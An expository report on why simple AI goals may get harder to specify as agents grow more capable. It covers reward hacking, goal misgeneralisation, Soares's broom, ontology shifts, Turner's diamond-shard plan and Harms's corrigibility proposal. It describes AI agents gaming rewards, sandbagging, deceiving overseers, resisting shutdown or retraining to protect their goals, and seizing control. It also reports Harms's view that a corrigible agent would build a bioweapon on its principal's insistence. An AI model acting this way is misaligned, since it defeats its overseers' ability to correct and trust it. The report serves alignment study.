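# Whether simple goals for AI agents get harder to specify as the agents grow more capable

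## What it means to give an AI agent a simple goal

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. Developers now build agents that write software, search the web and run other programs with little supervision, and they want to choose those agents' goals. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a one-sentence goal can be enough, and about whether giving an agent such a goal gets harder or easier as agents become more capable.

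A stock thought experiment is an agent whose goal is to maximise the amount of diamond. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, posed the open problem of writing a formula for an agent that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. He chose diamond because it can be defined in physical terms. A related page, *ontology identification*, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. With this definition, the designer avoids the longer task of describing human values.

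Even so, anyone who wanted a diamond-maximising agent would have three separate jobs to do.

One part of giving an agent a goal is specifying it, which means stating it in words, code or examples so that people can judge outcomes by it. The line about carbon bonds does this well, at least for a judge who can inspect atoms. But a short goal isn't necessarily well specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent given the goal "reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases" could bring prevalence to zero by eliminating all life.

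Another is to instil the goal, which means training an agent to pursue what the specification describes. Engineers have to build a training process around the sentence about carbon, and the resulting agent has to make diamond even in situations the training didn't cover.

Someone must then verify the result from outside. A jeweller can determine whether a stone is diamond. But inspecting the stone doesn't reveal whether the agent that produced it is pursuing diamond or the inspectors' approval, because an agent with either goal would hand over the same stones while the inspectors are watching. An answer about one of these jobs need not carry over to the others. Better jewellers' instruments, for example, would not help determine the agent's goal.

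"Goal" here means a top-level goal, something an agent pursues for its own sake. For a robot that fetches coffee, the coffee is the top-level goal and reaching the kitchen is a step on the way. Some steps are useful for almost any top-level goal, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. These are usually called instrumental drives. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." If the robot plans well enough and its only goal is coffee, its plan will include avoiding the off switch, even if nobody built a survival instinct into it.

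### Reward, proxies and two ways to miss

Engineers usually give a modern agent its goal through reinforcement learning rather than writing it in directly. A training process gives the agent's behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusts the agent to increase its expected future reward. According to Bengio and colleagues, the reward can come from people who rate the behaviour directly or from a program, called the reward function, that computes the rating. Engineers either write this program by hand or train a neural network to predict how a person would rate the behaviour.

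Engineers can't measure the total amount of diamond in the universe, so they reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. For a diamond agent, the proxy might be the number of stones that a camera recognises as diamonds. Scoring well on the proxy without achieving the intended outcome is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a 2017 case in which researchers tried to train a simulated claw to grab a ball, with human raters watching through a camera. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the raters rewarded it. In an experiment reported in the *International AI Safety Report*, people short of time rated a language model's summaries, and the model began to write summaries that were more convincing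 but less accurate. Some included invented quotations that the raters believed were real.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its reward is correct. Ngo and colleagues describe a toy game in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box used up one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it was useful to collect every key. The researchers then tested the agent in levels with more keys than boxes. It skilfully went on collecting keys it had no use for, because it had come to pursue keys for their own sake and not just as a means of opening boxes. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations despite a correct training reward. An agent that bumped into walls in the new levels would instead have lost its skill, which is a different and less worrying fault.

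The two failures can look the same from outside. Suppose the diamond agent fills a vault with cut glass. The specification may have been at fault because the camera counted glass as diamond. Or the reward may have been accurate, but every shiny stone in training happened to be a diamond, so the agent learned to seek shine. An observer can't tell which happened by looking at the glass. A better camera would fix the first problem, but the second calls for different training examples.

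People disagree about how far an agent's goal can be from the intended one before the difference matters. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a system that places slightly too much value on situations in which people drink green tea. The system is misaligned on the usual definitions, since its goal is undesirable from a human point of view, but it is hard to see how it would cause a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to any argument that runs from "the goal came out slightly wrong" to "disaster follows". It has less force for a maximiser. An agent that was meant to make diamond but makes glass has a goal that is only slightly wrong chemically, yet it still uses up all the matter it can reach.

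### What "simple" measures

A goal is simple if it has a short description in some language. Computer scientists make this idea exact with Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program in a given programming language that produces an object. For example, a 32-character string that repeats "ab" has a very short program (print "ab" sixteen times), while a random string of the same length has none much shorter than the string itself. If one treats a goal as a rule that assigns a score to every outcome, its complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the score.

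That makes simplicity depend on the choice of language, and a result known as the invariance theorem limits how much. Write K_A(x) for the complexity of an object x in language A, and K_B(x) for its complexity in language B. If both are general-purpose languages, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A, which is an A program that can run any B program. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program for x, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the languages swapped, so c is the length of the longer interpreter, which depends on the two languages but not on x.

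The choice of language can matter a lot for a simple goal, because the constant can be nearly the whole description. Suppose the interpreter is 10 million bits long. For an object that takes 10 billion bits to describe, the constant is a tenth of a per cent of that length, so the language hardly matters. But if two goals need 200 bits and 2,000 bits in language A, either could be the shorter one in language B, and either could need about 10 million bits, without contradicting the theorem.

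For example, *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical agent whose model of the world is a list of atoms. Each entry gives the atom's element as a number, 6 for carbon, and lists the atoms it is bonded to. In that language, a goal about diamond takes one line of code: count the 6s whose list contains exactly four 6s. If the language's basic terms are instead the brightness values of a camera's pixels, nothing in it corresponds to carbon. The description must then also explain light, lenses, solid objects, how some things are hidden behind others, and what distinguishes diamond from glass, and all of this is part of the constant.

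The designer also can't shorten the specification by leaving out the preamble. "Images that look like diamonds" is shorter to state in terms of pixels, but it is a different goal, and an agent could achieve it by taking over the camera and showing it pictures of diamonds. Yudkowsky's larger argument starts from this gap between a goal and the language used to state it. He argues that even a goal stated in terms of atoms can stop referring to what the designer meant when the agent revises its model of physics.

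The length of a goal in English is a misleading measure of its simplicity. "Maximise the amount of diamond" is five words long, and so is "let your operators correct you", a rough statement of corrigibility, which is an agent's disposition to help the people it serves understand it, correct it and shut it down. Described in terms of atoms, the diamond goal is still short, but nobody has a short definition of an operator or a correction. For a trained agent, a goal's simplicity depends on the concepts the agent formed in training, and nobody has a dictionary of those concepts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads a model to a particular output, and the methods that claim to explain a model's inner workings need heavy simplifying assumptions.

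No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Anyone can show that a goal is simple by writing a short description of it, such as one sentence or one line of code, and naming the language used. But there is no general method for showing that a goal has no short description, so a goal is usually called complicated because nobody has found a short description yet.

### What "more capable" measures

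Capability here means how well an agent achieves whatever it pursues. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they commonly use stand-ins such as model size (the number of adjustable values in the network), the number of training steps, and the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Bengio and colleagues add the amount of training data and the computation a model uses while working on a problem. These measures have mostly risen together over the past decade, so it is easy to treat them as one quantity.

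Model size and the number of training steps are both imperfect measures of an agent's capability. In a note to the 2025 safety report, its chair, Yoshua Bengio, discussed a jump in scores on some of the hardest tests then in use. Some of the newer models, including OpenAI's o3, had benefited from better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in stages) and from more computation when answering. Ranking agents by model size would miss these gains. Training an agent for more steps on the same reward makes it more skilful but also exposes it to more of that reward, so a change in behaviour after longer training could come from the added skill or from a shift in the goal itself.

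Benchmark scores are the measure of capability least connected to goals. The 2026 edition of the safety report describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Two models with similar benchmark scores can therefore treat users quite differently. Models also sometimes perform worse on purpose-built tests than in other settings, a pattern known as sandbagging.

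Ngo and colleagues offer a thought experiment about an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and another that predicts how much reward each result will bring. If engineers improve the part that predicts results, the agent makes fewer mistakes. But if the part that predicts reward is systematically biased, the same improvement also helps the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently. Improving the reward predictor would instead reduce the error in the goal. The claim that "more capable agents misbehave more" therefore isn't very informative without knowing which part improved and by what measure.

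### Harder, easier, or dependent on the goal

*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes from human-level to superhuman AI, assumes that the alignment problem will be sufficiently solved, and lists "Will superhuman AIs be easier or harder to align?" among its open questions.

Specifying a goal may get harder as agents grow more capable, because a stronger agent finds more of the gaps between what people wrote and what they meant, and because people struggle to judge work that is beyond them. It may instead get easier, because a stronger agent understands better what people mean and can help them check. Or the effect may depend on the goal. It might be quite different for a goal that doesn't conflict with the instrumental drives, such as making diamond, than for one that requires an agent to accept being switched off.

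The *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, is the nearest thing to an official verdict on this question. It was written by 96 experts, with an advisory panel whose members came from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. The report treats misspecification (a mismatch between the objective an AI system receives and its developer's intention) separately from goal misgeneralisation, and describes the evidence as mixed on whether each problem gets easier or harder to address as systems become more capable.

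The case that misspecification gets harder to avoid as AI systems grow more capable was that people will find it more difficult to give reliable feedback on more complex work, and that more capable systems exploit feedback more, at least in some settings. The case against was that training on human feedback had already substantially reduced some kinds of bad behaviour, such as offensive outputs, and that there was some evidence AI systems could help people give faster or more accurate feedback. However, these last two points are about what developers did and relate only loosely to the effects of capability, since a drop in offensive outputs after more feedback suggests only that feedback helps.

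There was encouraging evidence that misgeneralisation typically declines as a system receives more feedback and a wider range of examples. A more discouraging possibility, supported more by argument than by findings, was that a system that can tell when people are observing it could learn to behave well only then. The experts wrote that the available evidence left it largely unclear how likely this was in practice, and that there was little sign that misgeneralisation was a major cause of problems in the general-purpose systems of the time. They finished writing in early December 2024, so their assessment covers models that are now old.

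The February 2026 edition is less balanced. Its discussion of misalignment calls it unclear whether existing lines of research will suffice as systems become more capable, and cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback, without mentioning any encouraging trend. This is a change of emphasis rather than a new answer, because the experts also judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether and how the tendencies of today's systems would scale. Both editions concern whether AI systems conform to their developers' intentions in general. For a chatbot, those intentions are numerous and partly unwritten, so conclusions about them as a whole do not settle whether a five-word goal gets harder to specify as agents grow more capable.

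## The view that even simple goals get harder to specify

The most pessimistic view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others who have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies how to give goals to AI systems more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky concluded that the complexity of human values can't be the only reason it is hard to give an AI system a goal, because his diamond problem leaves those values out and he still judged it extremely hard, even with unlimited computing power.

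On this view, people who write down a goal leave out things they care about, and an agent that optimises hard will sacrifice whatever they left out. They also write the goal in terms of particular concepts, which an agent that learns may replace. Training an agent instead of programming it doesn't remove the difficulty, because many goals would produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in situations that training didn't cover. More capable agents get into more of those situations.

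### A broom that fills a cauldron

In his Google talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, Soares (2017) borrows a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In his version, Mickey programs the broom with a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, giving 1 to a full cauldron and 0 to an empty one. The broom estimates how likely each action is to leave the cauldron full and takes the best action it can find.

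This looks like a modest goal, since the score can't go above 1 and extra water earns nothing. But the broom can't be certain that the cauldron is full. If the probability is p, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

A few buckets might bring p, the probability that the cauldron is full, to 0.99. If the broom can raise p to 0.9999 by checking for leaks, topping up the water and barring the door, its expected score rises by 0.0099. The broom takes these steps even for such a small gain, because the function subtracts nothing for the extra effort. It will keep going at 0.9999 for the same reason, since any increase in p scores higher than stopping. In Soares's version, the broom keeps fetching water in case the cauldron leaks, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

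A weak broom would run out of ways to raise p at about 0.99 and stop, and Mickey could easily mistake this for moderation. He would discover that the function has no stopping point only if the broom were more capable and had more ways to raise p.

The function also omits almost everything Mickey cares about. Soares imagines a fuller version that subtracts 10 if the workshop floods and 1,000,000 if someone dies, and adds 0.2 if the result is funny. With these numbers, raising p from 0.99 to 0.9999 is worth 0.0099 to Mickey. He would accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood to get it, or about a 1 in 100 million chance of a death, while the broom would accept any chance of either.

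In a 2016 talk at Stanford, abridged as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky explained how this depends on capability. If a robot could only leave the cauldron full or leave it empty, the short function would work, because the option that scored highest would also be the best one for Mickey. The function fails when the robot is advanced enough to have other options, some of which score slightly higher but are far worse for Mickey. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Soares quotes, makes the point more generally, saying that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values.

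An obvious fix is to penalize the broom for effort. Suppose that each round of checking halves the remaining chance of failure, and that Mickey subtracts 0.001 from the broom's score per round. If the chance of success starts at 0.99, the first three rounds raise it by 0.005, 0.0025 and 0.00125. A fourth would add only 0.000625, which is less than the penalty, so the broom stops at 0.99875.

But the effort penalty limits only how much the broom does, and Mickey also cares about what the broom does. Opening a sluice gate might take no more effort than one round of checking and raise the probability to 0.9999. The broom would lose 0.001 for the effort and gain 0.0099 from the higher probability, so it would open the gate and flood the workshop. A more capable broom will find more plans like this because it can do more with the same effort. Mickey must also make sure that "effort" includes the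 work of any other brooms his broom sets going.

Mickey could instead penalize side effects. In his talk, Yudkowsky considers subtracting a measure of the robot's impact on the world from the original score. The simplest measure counts how many things in the robot's model of the world an action disturbs. This appears to work while the robot is fairly weak, but then the robot discovers gravity and learns that moving any particle slightly affects every other particle it can influence. Every action now disturbs everything, so every action carries the same penalty. If the penalty is 40, a full cauldron scores −39 and an empty one −40. The difference is still 1, so the robot behaves as if there were no penalty.

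A better measure might add up how far each action moves things, compared with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. Yudkowsky describes three ways this could fail. A robot that cures a patient's cancer could reduce its measured impact by making sure the patient dies anyway. In a chaotic system such as the weather, any small action eventually changes where every air molecule goes, so the robot might as well rearrange the atmosphere to suit itself. The robot could also deceive people into thinking it had done nothing. These objections show that the definition of "side effect" has to survive the same search for loopholes as the original goal, though they don't prove that no good measure exists. Soares listed both impact measures and "mild optimization", a formal version of not trying too hard, as open research problems.

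### When the agent stops believing in atoms

The discovery of gravity ruined the impact penalty, even though the penalty hadn't changed. A change in the agent's concepts, known as an ontology shift, can do the same to the goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its model may not contain atoms, and the goal no longer determines which states are good. Programmers could avoid this by keeping the agent's ontology (the set of things its model contains) fixed, but de Blanc notes that such an agent wouldn't be very powerful.

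Programmers could also define the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same format even if its beliefs about physics change. De Blanc rejects this because the agent could tamper with its sensors, which is also why a goal about images of diamonds fails.

He proposed translating the goal instead. The idea is to find a mapping that takes each state in the new model to the old states it most resembles, with a probability for each. The agent then scores a new state by averaging the scores of the old ones:

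new score of s = sum over old states r of (probability that s corresponds to r) × (old score of r).

De Blanc's program finds the mapping together with one in the other direction, adjusting both until either model can be used in place of the other. Suppose the agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back. The answer should be nearly the same as the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

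De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched from ten random starting points, and the table shows the best mapping it found. The last column applies the same mapping to a goal he didn't test, standing in the second cell.

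| Cell in the new corridor | Matching cell in the old corridor | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal stays the same because the agent can detect when it is at an end. The other goal changes slightly, giving half credit for a cell that didn't exist in the old model. An agent that could easily reach cell 3 might settle for it, and the original goal doesn't determine whether that would be a mistake. De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and it takes too much computation for large ones.

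For diamond, the definition to translate is a longer version of the line about carbon bonds. Yudkowsky defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. He scores a history of the universe by the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, measuring time along each atom's own path, as relativity does. A designer could write the cruder version, the one-line program that counts carbon entries in a list of atoms, without knowing about protons.

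If the agent now replaces its model with one built from quantum fields, the list of atoms disappears. An atom in the new model is a pattern in the fields, and nothing is labeled "carbon". The program has nothing to count, so every possible future scores zero, whether it is full of diamond or has none. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer any action to another.

The designer might try to prevent this by allowing the agent to consider only universes made of classical atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, argues that the agent would still have to account for the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation left would be that it lives inside a larger world of classical atoms, where a gigantic computer simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the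 amount of diamond in that larger world and ignore the diamond here, which it would consider only part of a simulation.

A sensible agent would instead decide that carbon had always been nuclei with six protons, and carry on. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, and in 2015 it had no candidate formula for it. The step also involves choices that the old goal doesn't settle. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition includes it because it allows any number of neutrons, but a designer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have specified that. The agent might ask its programmers what they meant, but it would need to find them first, and if its definition of "programmers" also refers to atoms, the same problem returns.

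An agent that makes gemstones could face this problem long before it discovers any new physics, because a practical agent wouldn't model everything atom by atom. It might think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, and it could find a more efficient way to represent diamond.

People do seem to manage this step. When physicists revised their account of matter in the twentieth century, jewellers went on valuing the same stones. So at least human brains have some procedure that works, and de Blanc suggested studying it. The diamond argument is therefore strongest against a goal that someone writes directly into one model of the world, and weaker against an agent that has learned what diamond is roughly as people do, from examples and at several levels of detail.

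### Why training may not help

Developers of modern AI agents rely on that kind of learning. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue that such learning will not be enough for agents that can carry out scientific projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or curing cancer.

Barnett and Gillen argue that in a project such as curing cancer, nobody knows in advance which steps will work, so people must define the task by its outcome. Because the obstacles are varied and hard to foresee, an agent that succeeds must be good at finding ways to bring about an outcome despite them. They conclude that the agent's behaviour will look like the pursuit of goals. It must also learn new facts and skills as it works, so the agent that finishes the project will differ from the one its developers trained and will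 face situations that the training did not include.

Training rewards outward behaviour, which leaves many features of the agent's goal undetermined. For instance, an agent that pursues diamond and one that pursues the inspectors' approval behave alike as long as only real diamonds pass inspection. Once both agents know enough chemistry to make a convincing fake, their goals stay the same but their behaviour differs, because a fake satisfies only the second agent's goal.

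Barnett and Gillen describe training as an imprecise way to "specify" goals, but in this report's terms their complaint is mostly about instilling goals. They compare the problem to a case where people know what to tell the AI to do and still can't make it do that safely, so a perfect definition of diamond would not answer their argument.

Soares argues that a more capable agent may not correct such an error by itself. A false belief about the world makes the agent worse at achieving its goal, so it has an incentive to find the mistake. It has no similar incentive to correct a wrong goal, because pursuing that goal well still counts as success by its own standard. Greater capability therefore tends to improve the agent's beliefs but leave its goal unchanged. The agent could understand perfectly that its makers wanted diamond and still pursue something else.

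His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured the spread of genes, and it produced people who care about love, justice, good food and much else. They use birth control, which would make no sense if their goal were to spread their genes. So a simple criterion did produce a general intelligence with different goals. But our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have given them a desire for it. It is easier to instil a desire for diamond in an agent that already has a good concept of diamond when the rewards begin.

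The argument from the number of possible goals also has a gap, because a long list of goals that fit the training makes the intended goal unlikely only if training has no preference for it. Similarly, many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but a method that favours smooth curves will often choose one close to the truth. Barnett and Gillen say that their work does not focus on which solutions training tends to favour. They also say that some of their sections probably contain mistakes, which could plausibly change their conclusions dramatically. They claim only that a safe agent is unlikely with current methods, not that one is impossible.

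One could also dispute their picture of science. A chess program searches hard for winning moves but does not try to affect anything outside the game, and perhaps an agent could search for good theories in the same contained way. This seems plausible for proving theorems but less so for curing cancer, where the agent has to arrange experiments and obtain equipment.

### Turner's plan for a diamond agent

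Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, replied with a detailed story in which ordinary training methods produce an agent that makes a lot of diamond. The agent in the story also kills everyone, but this doesn't count against the plan because Turner had set aside the goal of protecting people.

Before giving any rewards, the developers in this story train a large network to predict images, text and other data, including more material about diamonds than usual. They then train it to imitate people, including people who walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end of this stage the network should have its own concept of diamond, much like the human one, without anyone having to write a definition.

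Next the developers reward the agent for approaching a diamond. They also replace the diamond with other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and penalise the agent for approaching those. The agent doesn't yet understand that it is in training, so it can't behave well just to get through training. Turner expects the rewards to strengthen a simple tendency to approach a diamond when one is nearby. He calls this a shard, a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular circumstances.

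The tasks then get harder. The agent solves mazes and wins games of simulated chess, and finds a diamond at the end of each. Because diamonds are present at every reward, the diamond shard grows more than any other. The developers also offer gambles. For example, they might penalise the agent for choosing two certain diamonds and reward it for choosing a 50 per cent chance of five. The gamble gives 2.5 diamonds on average, so this teaches the agent to try for more. The agent keeps learning about the world, but it still uses the concept of diamond because doing so keeps leading to rewards.

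Eventually the agent understands its own training and sees that further training could change what it cares about. An agent that cares mainly about diamonds predicts that such a change would lead to fewer diamonds, so it acts to prevent it. By now it also has other shards, including ones for power, games and human approval. The agent reaches a compromise among its shards that gives diamonds the largest share, and it makes large amounts of diamond from then on.

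Soares replied in October 2022 that he doubted the training could produce an agent that was both intelligent and concerned with diamond. He argued that an agent rewarded only for walking up to diamonds won't learn to think, and that tasks that require thinking will also reward other goals, such as understanding the world. The agent's interest in diamonds would probably be mixed with an interest in glitter, in stones of a certain cut, or in being near diamonds rather than having more of them.

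Soares objected most strongly to the last part of the story, where the agent sorts out its conflicting shards. When people reflect on their values, their strongest feelings don't always win. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel only faint unease about it, and decide on reflection that the unease was right. Soares saw no argument that an agent's reflection would settle on diamond in particular. If it settled on a mixture of goals close to diamond but not quite it, the best way to satisfy that mixture would probably be to fill the universe with something that isn't diamond.

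Turner agreed that the agent would acquire other goals, and that confusing diamonds with similar things was one of the main ways his plan could fail. But he thought fairly simple changes to the training could plausibly prevent this confusion. He also defended the last part of the story, arguing that an agent that makes decisions mainly based on how many diamonds will result would reject any settlement that led to few of them.

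Both accept that training produces a mixture of goals. They disagree about whether an agent whose mixture includes a strong concern for diamond will still produce diamond once it is capable enough to reconsider its own values. Turner's defence is reasonable, but it would protect a wrong goal equally well, since an agent that had come to care mainly about shiny stones would guard that preference just as carefully. His plan therefore depends heavily on the early stage, when the developers are trying to teach the agent to distinguish diamonds from sapphires and chairs.

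Soares and Turner also had different aims. Soares wanted to use the diamond problem to learn how to build an agent that definitely optimises one simple thing. In a December 2022 note, Turner said that he wasn't trying to get a diamond maximiser, and that it seemed extremely hard to produce an agent that settles on optimising a single quantity. So although Turner criticises the pessimistic view, he largely agrees with it about the literal goal "maximise the amount of diamond", but disputes that anyone needs an agent with that goal.

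Turner listed the effect of an ontology shift among his open questions. An agent that thinks of itself as a robot and then discovers that it runs on a group of servers may no longer know what it means to be near a diamond. He was more hopeful about the early stage, because researchers can study in today's smaller networks whether a diamond concept forms and whether rewards attach to it. A commenter on his post questioned how well such results would apply to larger networks. The plan relies on early learning to shape later learning, but each training step changes a larger network less, so early learning may have less influence as networks grow. Larger networks usually train on more data, which might make up for this. If it doesn't, a concern for diamond that lasts in a small network might not last in a large one.

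## The view that a simple goal is the best target

Max Harms, who also works at MIRI, shares most of this pessimism. He wants companies to stop trying to build AI systems more intelligent than people, but he argues that if they go ahead, the choice of goal still matters. In *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), the overview of a series of essays, he proposed making corrigibility the agent's only top-level goal (CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target"). He expects an attempt to build such systems to end badly even if the developers follow this proposal.

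The proposal rests on four claims. Training is more likely to instil a simple goal than a complicated one. An agent with the proposed goal has no reason to protect it from change. Developers can therefore correct an agent whose goal came out slightly wrong. Adding any other top-level goal would give the agent reasons to resist correction.

Harms agrees that diamond is a simpler goal than corrigibility. He imagines researchers training a diamond-maximising agent in a place where it can't escape or deceive them, and he thinks they would succeed after enough failures. Without those protections, an early agent that cared about something close to diamond would defend that goal, and the researchers might not get another try. Harms thinks corrigibility may still be easier to instil, because an agent that was nearly corrigible would let its developers try again.

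### One goal behind many behaviours

An agent's principal is the person or group it is meant to serve. In Harms's account, a corrigible agent works to keep its principal informed and in control. It reports its own flaws, prefers actions that are easy to reverse, checks before doing anything drastic, and shuts down when the principal tells it to.

Harms has listed more than thirty behaviours of this kind, but he doesn't want developers to instil them as separate goals, because they sometimes conflict. Suppose a spaceship's captain tells an agent to shut down while it has the life-support system in pieces. An agent with immediate shutdown as a top-level goal might stop at once and leave the crew to die. Harms's agent would point out the problem and offer to put the system back together first, because the captain has to be alive to control or correct anything.

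Harms debated his proposal with Jeremy Gillen, Barnett's co-author, in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast Doom Debates. In it, Harms compared a list of desired behaviours to a list of parts for a ship. A builder who only follows the list may produce a ship that capsizes, because nobody thought to write down what keeps it upright, but one who understands seaworthiness can work out what is missing. Harms hopes that an agent trained on many examples of corrigible behaviour will similarly learn the one idea behind them.

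This requires corrigibility to be one idea. Peter McCluskey, who restated the proposal for a wider audience in December 2024, considers corrigibility less complex than democracy and thinks developers could train a language model to understand it fairly well. But he worried that attempts to describe it had produced a variety of concepts, many of which didn't look workable. Harms has suggested asking many people what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in a given situation. If most gave the same answer, that would be good evidence that they had a single, fairly simple concept in mind.

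In the debate, Gillen objected that agreement among people wouldn't be enough, because a simple goal is easier to instil only if the training process also favours it as the simplest explanation of the examples. As in the earlier problem about languages, a goal with a short description in human concepts may need a long one in the concepts a network has formed. Harms replied that simplicity is relative, and that he had written about corrigibility far better than he could have written about moral philosophy. That supports his claim that corrigibility is simpler for a person to describe than human values, but it doesn't show that corrigibility is simple in a network's concepts.

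### Why Harms wants no second goal

Developers might prefer an agent that is corrigible and also has a goal of its own, such as making paperclips. Harms thinks such an agent is dangerous because caring about paperclips gives it a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and nobody can be sure that its corrigibility will override that reason.

MIRI researchers worked on a version of this problem around 2014. They wanted an agent that would make paperclips until someone pressed a stop button and then accept being stopped. Harms describes how they combined a score for paperclips with a score for being off, so that the agent would be indifferent to whether anyone pressed the button. But the agent had no reason to build this indifference into a successor. Harms compares this approach to growing an animal's organs separately and then stitching them together. He claims that an agent whose only goal is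 corrigibility would make its successor corrigible too, because a successor that ignored the principal would take away the principal's control.

McCluskey extends the point to goals that sound harmless. Suppose developers train an AI system not to depict violence, and avoiding such depictions becomes a goal in itself. If they later want the system to show accurately how a company is mistreating animals, it might resist retraining, because retraining would lead to more depictions of violence. McCluskey would rather have the system avoid violent images because its principal has asked it to, so that the principal can change the instruction later.

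Companies today generally mix goals. Harms's example is a chatbot trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. A user asks it for help setting up a laboratory, saying they are developing a vaccine against engineered viruses. Helping could save lives, but the user may be lying and want to make a weapon. The chatbot must decide for itself how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, while Harms's agent would refer the request to its principal, the company.

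Potham and Harms (2025), in a paper version of the proposal, claim that the single goal would change the agent's instrumental drives. The agent would still protect itself, but only to maintain its principal's control.

The goal can leave out ethics because it hands all ethical decisions to the principal, so choosing the principal becomes a difficult problem that the specification doesn't solve. Harms thinks that if the principal insists, his agent should build a biological weapon after checking repeatedly that the principal understands the consequences. He therefore wants the principal to be a small group of wise and benevolent people, and he has said that shutting down AI development would be better than giving such an agent to most people. McCluskey thinks it would be enough for most leading companies to have competent, non-villainous leaders who agree to share power.

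### Near misses that developers can correct

The claim that a partly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), he considers AI systems that help design their successors. A system with a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences would normally pass on the distortion, because it would want successors that share its own preferences. A corrigible system would instead try to build a successor that shares the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences imperfectly, but it can tell that the overseer would want the successor to know them more accurately. Each generation should therefore improve on the last.

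Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts. If he is right, developers only need to make the first agent corrigible enough that it then moves toward perfect corrigibility.

Harms adopted this idea but disagreed with Christiano about how to get corrigibility. Christiano expected it to appear in any agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, since overseers want to be able to switch their machines off. Harms considers this fragile. If such an agent overestimates how much people care about happiness, it has a reason not to report the mistake, because its developers would fix it and, by the agent's flawed measure, future people would be worse off. Making corrigibility the top-level goal is meant to remove that reason.

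To show why the choice of goal matters, Harms compares what might happen when developers narrowly miss different goals. If they tried to build an agent that only wants to switch itself off, they might get one that wants to make sure nobody ever switches it on again, and it might take over the world to prevent that. Another near miss might switch itself off harmlessly, but it wouldn't help the developers find the error. A nearly corrigible agent might notice that certain instructions would make it start disobeying its principal and report this flaw to the developers before anyone exploited it.

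Some near misses on corrigibility may be harder to correct. Suppose developers want the agent to serve the joint decisions of Alice, Bob and Carol. If it mistakenly serves only Alice, she can still order it to shut down so that they can fix the error. But if it serves Alice as she would be after much more reflection, it may refuse her order so that it can later serve that future Alice. Harms guesses, with low confidence, that a long conversation with the real Alice would eventually persuade it to shut down. He calls identifying the principal one of the weaker points in his plan.

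Harms also acknowledged in 2024 that learning to be competent could make an agent less corrigible, because the agent also learns to protect itself from interference. He didn't know whether this effect would be stronger than any tendency to stay corrigible, and he suggested that experiments with different goals could help to find out.

### A small improvement may need a different system

In November 2025, Harms accepted an objection from Gillen to the picture of the bowl. In that picture, two agents are close together if they are about equally corrigible. But developers can move an agent within the picture only by changing the system that produces its behaviour, and two systems that behave almost identically may have very different designs.

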